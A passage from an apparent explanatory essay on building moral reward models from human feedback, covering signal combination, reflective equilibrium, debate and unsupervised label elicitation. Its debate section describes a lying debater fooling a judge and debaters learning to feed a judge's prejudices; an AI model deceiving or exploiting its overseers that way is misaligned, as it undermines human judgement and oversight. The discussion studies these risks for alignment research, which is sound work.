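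They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward only weakly predicted how well the agent trained on it performed. Agents controlling a humanoid robot came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward. Reducing the error variance, which is all averaging can do, may therefore not produce a better assistant.

The researchers simulated all the feedback, computing it from a known reward or from expert agents trained on that reward, so all six types had the same target. They simulated mistakes with random noise from a truncated normal distribution, and they recommend replacing this with errors measured in people. The simulation also left out conflicting emotions, such as an annotator's fondness for a robot that walks badly. Even in these favourable conditions, combining signals did not reliably beat the best single one, so a developer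 shouldn't assume that combining moral verdicts with smiles will.

### Using one signal to check another

A developer can use the verdict to set the score and the emotion only to choose which verdicts to recheck. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 5% of verdicts are slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and that the annotator's emotion conflicts with her verdict in 80% of slips and 20% of sound verdicts. Conflicts then occur in 23% of cases (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), and only about 17% of these (0.04/0.23) are slips.

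Deleting the conflicting cases would discard almost five sound verdicts for every slip. Most of the deleted cases would also be ones people have mixed feelings about, like the nurse's, so the reward model would learn only from easy ones. Asking the annotator to confirm her answer is better.

Written reasons can help to show how strongly she holds her verdict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, annotators' comments contained considerable information about how strongly they preferred a response, beyond which one they chose. The information disappeared when the researchers shuffled the comments among annotators. (Some annotators may simply have written "slightly better".)

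In the survey, the text of the two responses alone explained 10.4% of the variation in annotator disagreement overall, but only 0.6% in the general subset. Developers therefore probably can't identify divisive cases by reading the responses, and need more than one annotator's judgment to find them.

### Asking again after reflection

John Rawls proposed a method for resolving conflicts among a person's moral views, called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from "considered judgments", which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for principles that explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgments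 agree.

In the nurse case, the annotator might start with the principle that nobody should deceive a patient. She then considers a man with severe dementia who asks every hour for his dead wife, and a carer who tells him his wife has gone shopping. The annotator thinks the carer did right, so she narrows her principle to forbid deceiving only patients who could still use the truth. The nurse's patient was lucid and could have written to his son, so she still judges the nurse's lie wrong. If he had only minutes to live, the new principle would permit the lie, and she would have to accept that or revise the principle again. She may also decide that her warmth was a response to the nurse's motives, which would remove the conflict with her verdict.

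Rawls distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches mostly by making her existing views consistent, from the wide version, which requires her to consider all the plausible principles and the arguments for them. Nobody can complete the wide version, but a developer could approximate it by showing annotators good arguments on both sides and a few related cases before asking for their verdicts again.

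*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) applies a similar idea to AI. It suggests that asking people "Do you prefer A or B?" may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument, because direct questions mostly draw quick, intuitive answers. It also considers one possible definition of an aligned system, based on the answers people would give with unlimited knowledge and time and with help to avoid their biases. No annotator has answered under these conditions, so any verdict given today is only a proxy for human values in this sense.

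Irving and Askell discuss debate as a way to get closer to that target. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. One system might argue that the dying man would have waited for a second call, and the other might reply that he lost consciousness within the hour. An annotator who would have thought of neither point can still judge which matters more. AI systems could not hold such debates in 2019, so the two researchers proposed experiments with people in all the roles.

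In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and one of them lied. The layperson judging the debate picked the liar because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert hadn't noticed. Letting the judge ask questions throughout a second debate fixed the problem.

The case for learning from considered judgements is strongest when the reward model is meant to capture what people would conclude on reflection, since asking annotators after they have reflected at least aims at that conclusion. This approach also lets emotions and reasons influence the verdict without assigning them fixed weights. But experiments on whether reflection changes moral verdicts have replicated poorly, so it is uncertain how much reflection would change annotators' answers.

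### Bias, eloquence and disagreement that remains

One objection is that reflection can entrench a bias. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that initial confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a person could end up with a set of beliefs that fit together and are all wrong. Irving and Askell describe a similar danger in debate. If a judge accepts statements that reinforce her prejudice, the debaters will learn to supply them. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the answers of good judges and worsens those of bad ones, but they don't know which group most people belong to.

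Defenders of wide reflection reply that it includes what psychologists know about bias. An annotator who learns that the order of cases affects her verdicts can try to correct for it. But she can correct only for what she recognises as bias, and professional philosophers were no less vulnerable to order effects after reflecting.

A developer can test for some biases without knowing the right verdict. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. They suggest testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce the difference. Similarly, a developer could change the nurse's name and check whether the verdicts differ less after reflection. If they do, reflection has helped in this respect.

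Another objection is that reflection favours articulate people. An annotator who senses that the lie was disrespectful but can't state a principle may seem to have no reason at all. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews about Julie and Mark, students gave up reasons they still believed when questioned, although none changed their verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty for attempts to involve the public, since many people may have no general moral principles. One proposed solution is to take only judgements about particular cases from the public and leave the theorising to philosophers. In an annotation project, however, the designers would probably do the theorising, and the result would be closer to their own considered view than to the annotators'. A simpler precaution is to let annotators read arguments instead of writing them, and keep a verdict without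 defending it.

Reflection may also fail to produce agreement. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she started and how her reflection went. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends tracing where two people diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision at that point. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. This position is reasonable, but a reward model still has to return one score. If 60% of annotators condemn the lie after reflection and 40% excuse it, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41, the same as for a 60/40 split before reflection, although the developer has learned that the disagreement isn't due to haste.

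Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to persist. They count a system as aligned if it recognises its own uncertainty and chooses actions that work however that uncertainty is resolved. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, they think it is usually safe to wait and let people deliberate further. A reward model could apply this to the nurse case by giving its highest score to a reply that explains both views. That would suit a user curious about the story, but it would be less helpful to a nurse who has to decide tonight what to tell a patient, because saying nothing would also affect the patient.

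### Moral labels without human labels

If human signals conflict and reflection doesn't settle the matter, a developer may want to stop asking annotators. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, propose drawing moral labels from a base model, a language model that has learned from text but has had no further training as an assistant. They used an existing algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which works as follows:

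1. It gives random labels, "true" or "false", to a few moral claims.
2. It proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for one it has already labelled, and corrects any contradictions.
3. It scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

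The researchers tested four open models on about 2,000 claims from the Norm Bank, the collection of judgements behind Delphi. Every model's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time, more often than those of the ordinary chat version of the same model. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on its own labels. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense items from ETHICS, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

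They also trained a reward model that started from 4,000 of these labels. Its accuracy on the Norm Bank was 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of a version trained on human labels. An assistant trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with an assistant trained against the human-supervised version. The first assistant's reward model was no more accurate, so its advantage must come from something that Norm Bank accuracy doesn't measure.

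The method trains without human labels but still needs them for testing. Alizadeh and colleagues could tell that they had elicited moral judgement, rather than some other consistent pattern, only because the results matched what people had said. They cite earlier work showing that labels can be consistent and still track an irrelevant feature. Predicting labels from one another is meant to reduce this risk, but a model could presumably also label acts coherently by how impolite they are. Brandt's complaint that beliefs can fit together and all be wrong applies here too, and more strongly, because no person has considered the labels and accepted them. Parts of both benchmarks may also have been in the models' training data, since the original datasets have been public for years. The models learned about morality from human writing, so the method still relies on a human signal, though nobody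 knows which people it came from.

The researchers' test for social bias still has this problem to some extent. They asked the models whether each of 213 groups has various human rights and counted every denial as an error. By that count, the elicited labels had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 11.97% for the base models. But a model that says people in a certain country don't have a right to a fair trial may be describing that country accurately. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said that people "should" have the right.

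A developer who wants to know whether labels elicited from a model are better than human ones can't use ordinary human verdicts as the standard, because every disagreement would then count against the model. She could instead take the cases where the two labels differ, hide which one came from the model, and ask new annotators to judge the cases after considering arguments on both sides. If they mostly sided with the model, that would be some evidence that it had avoided the original annotators' hasty mistakes, although the new annotators and the model could still share a bias. If the original annotators were supposed to have authority over the answer, the developer wouldn't be entitled to replace them even if the new annotators sided with the model every time.
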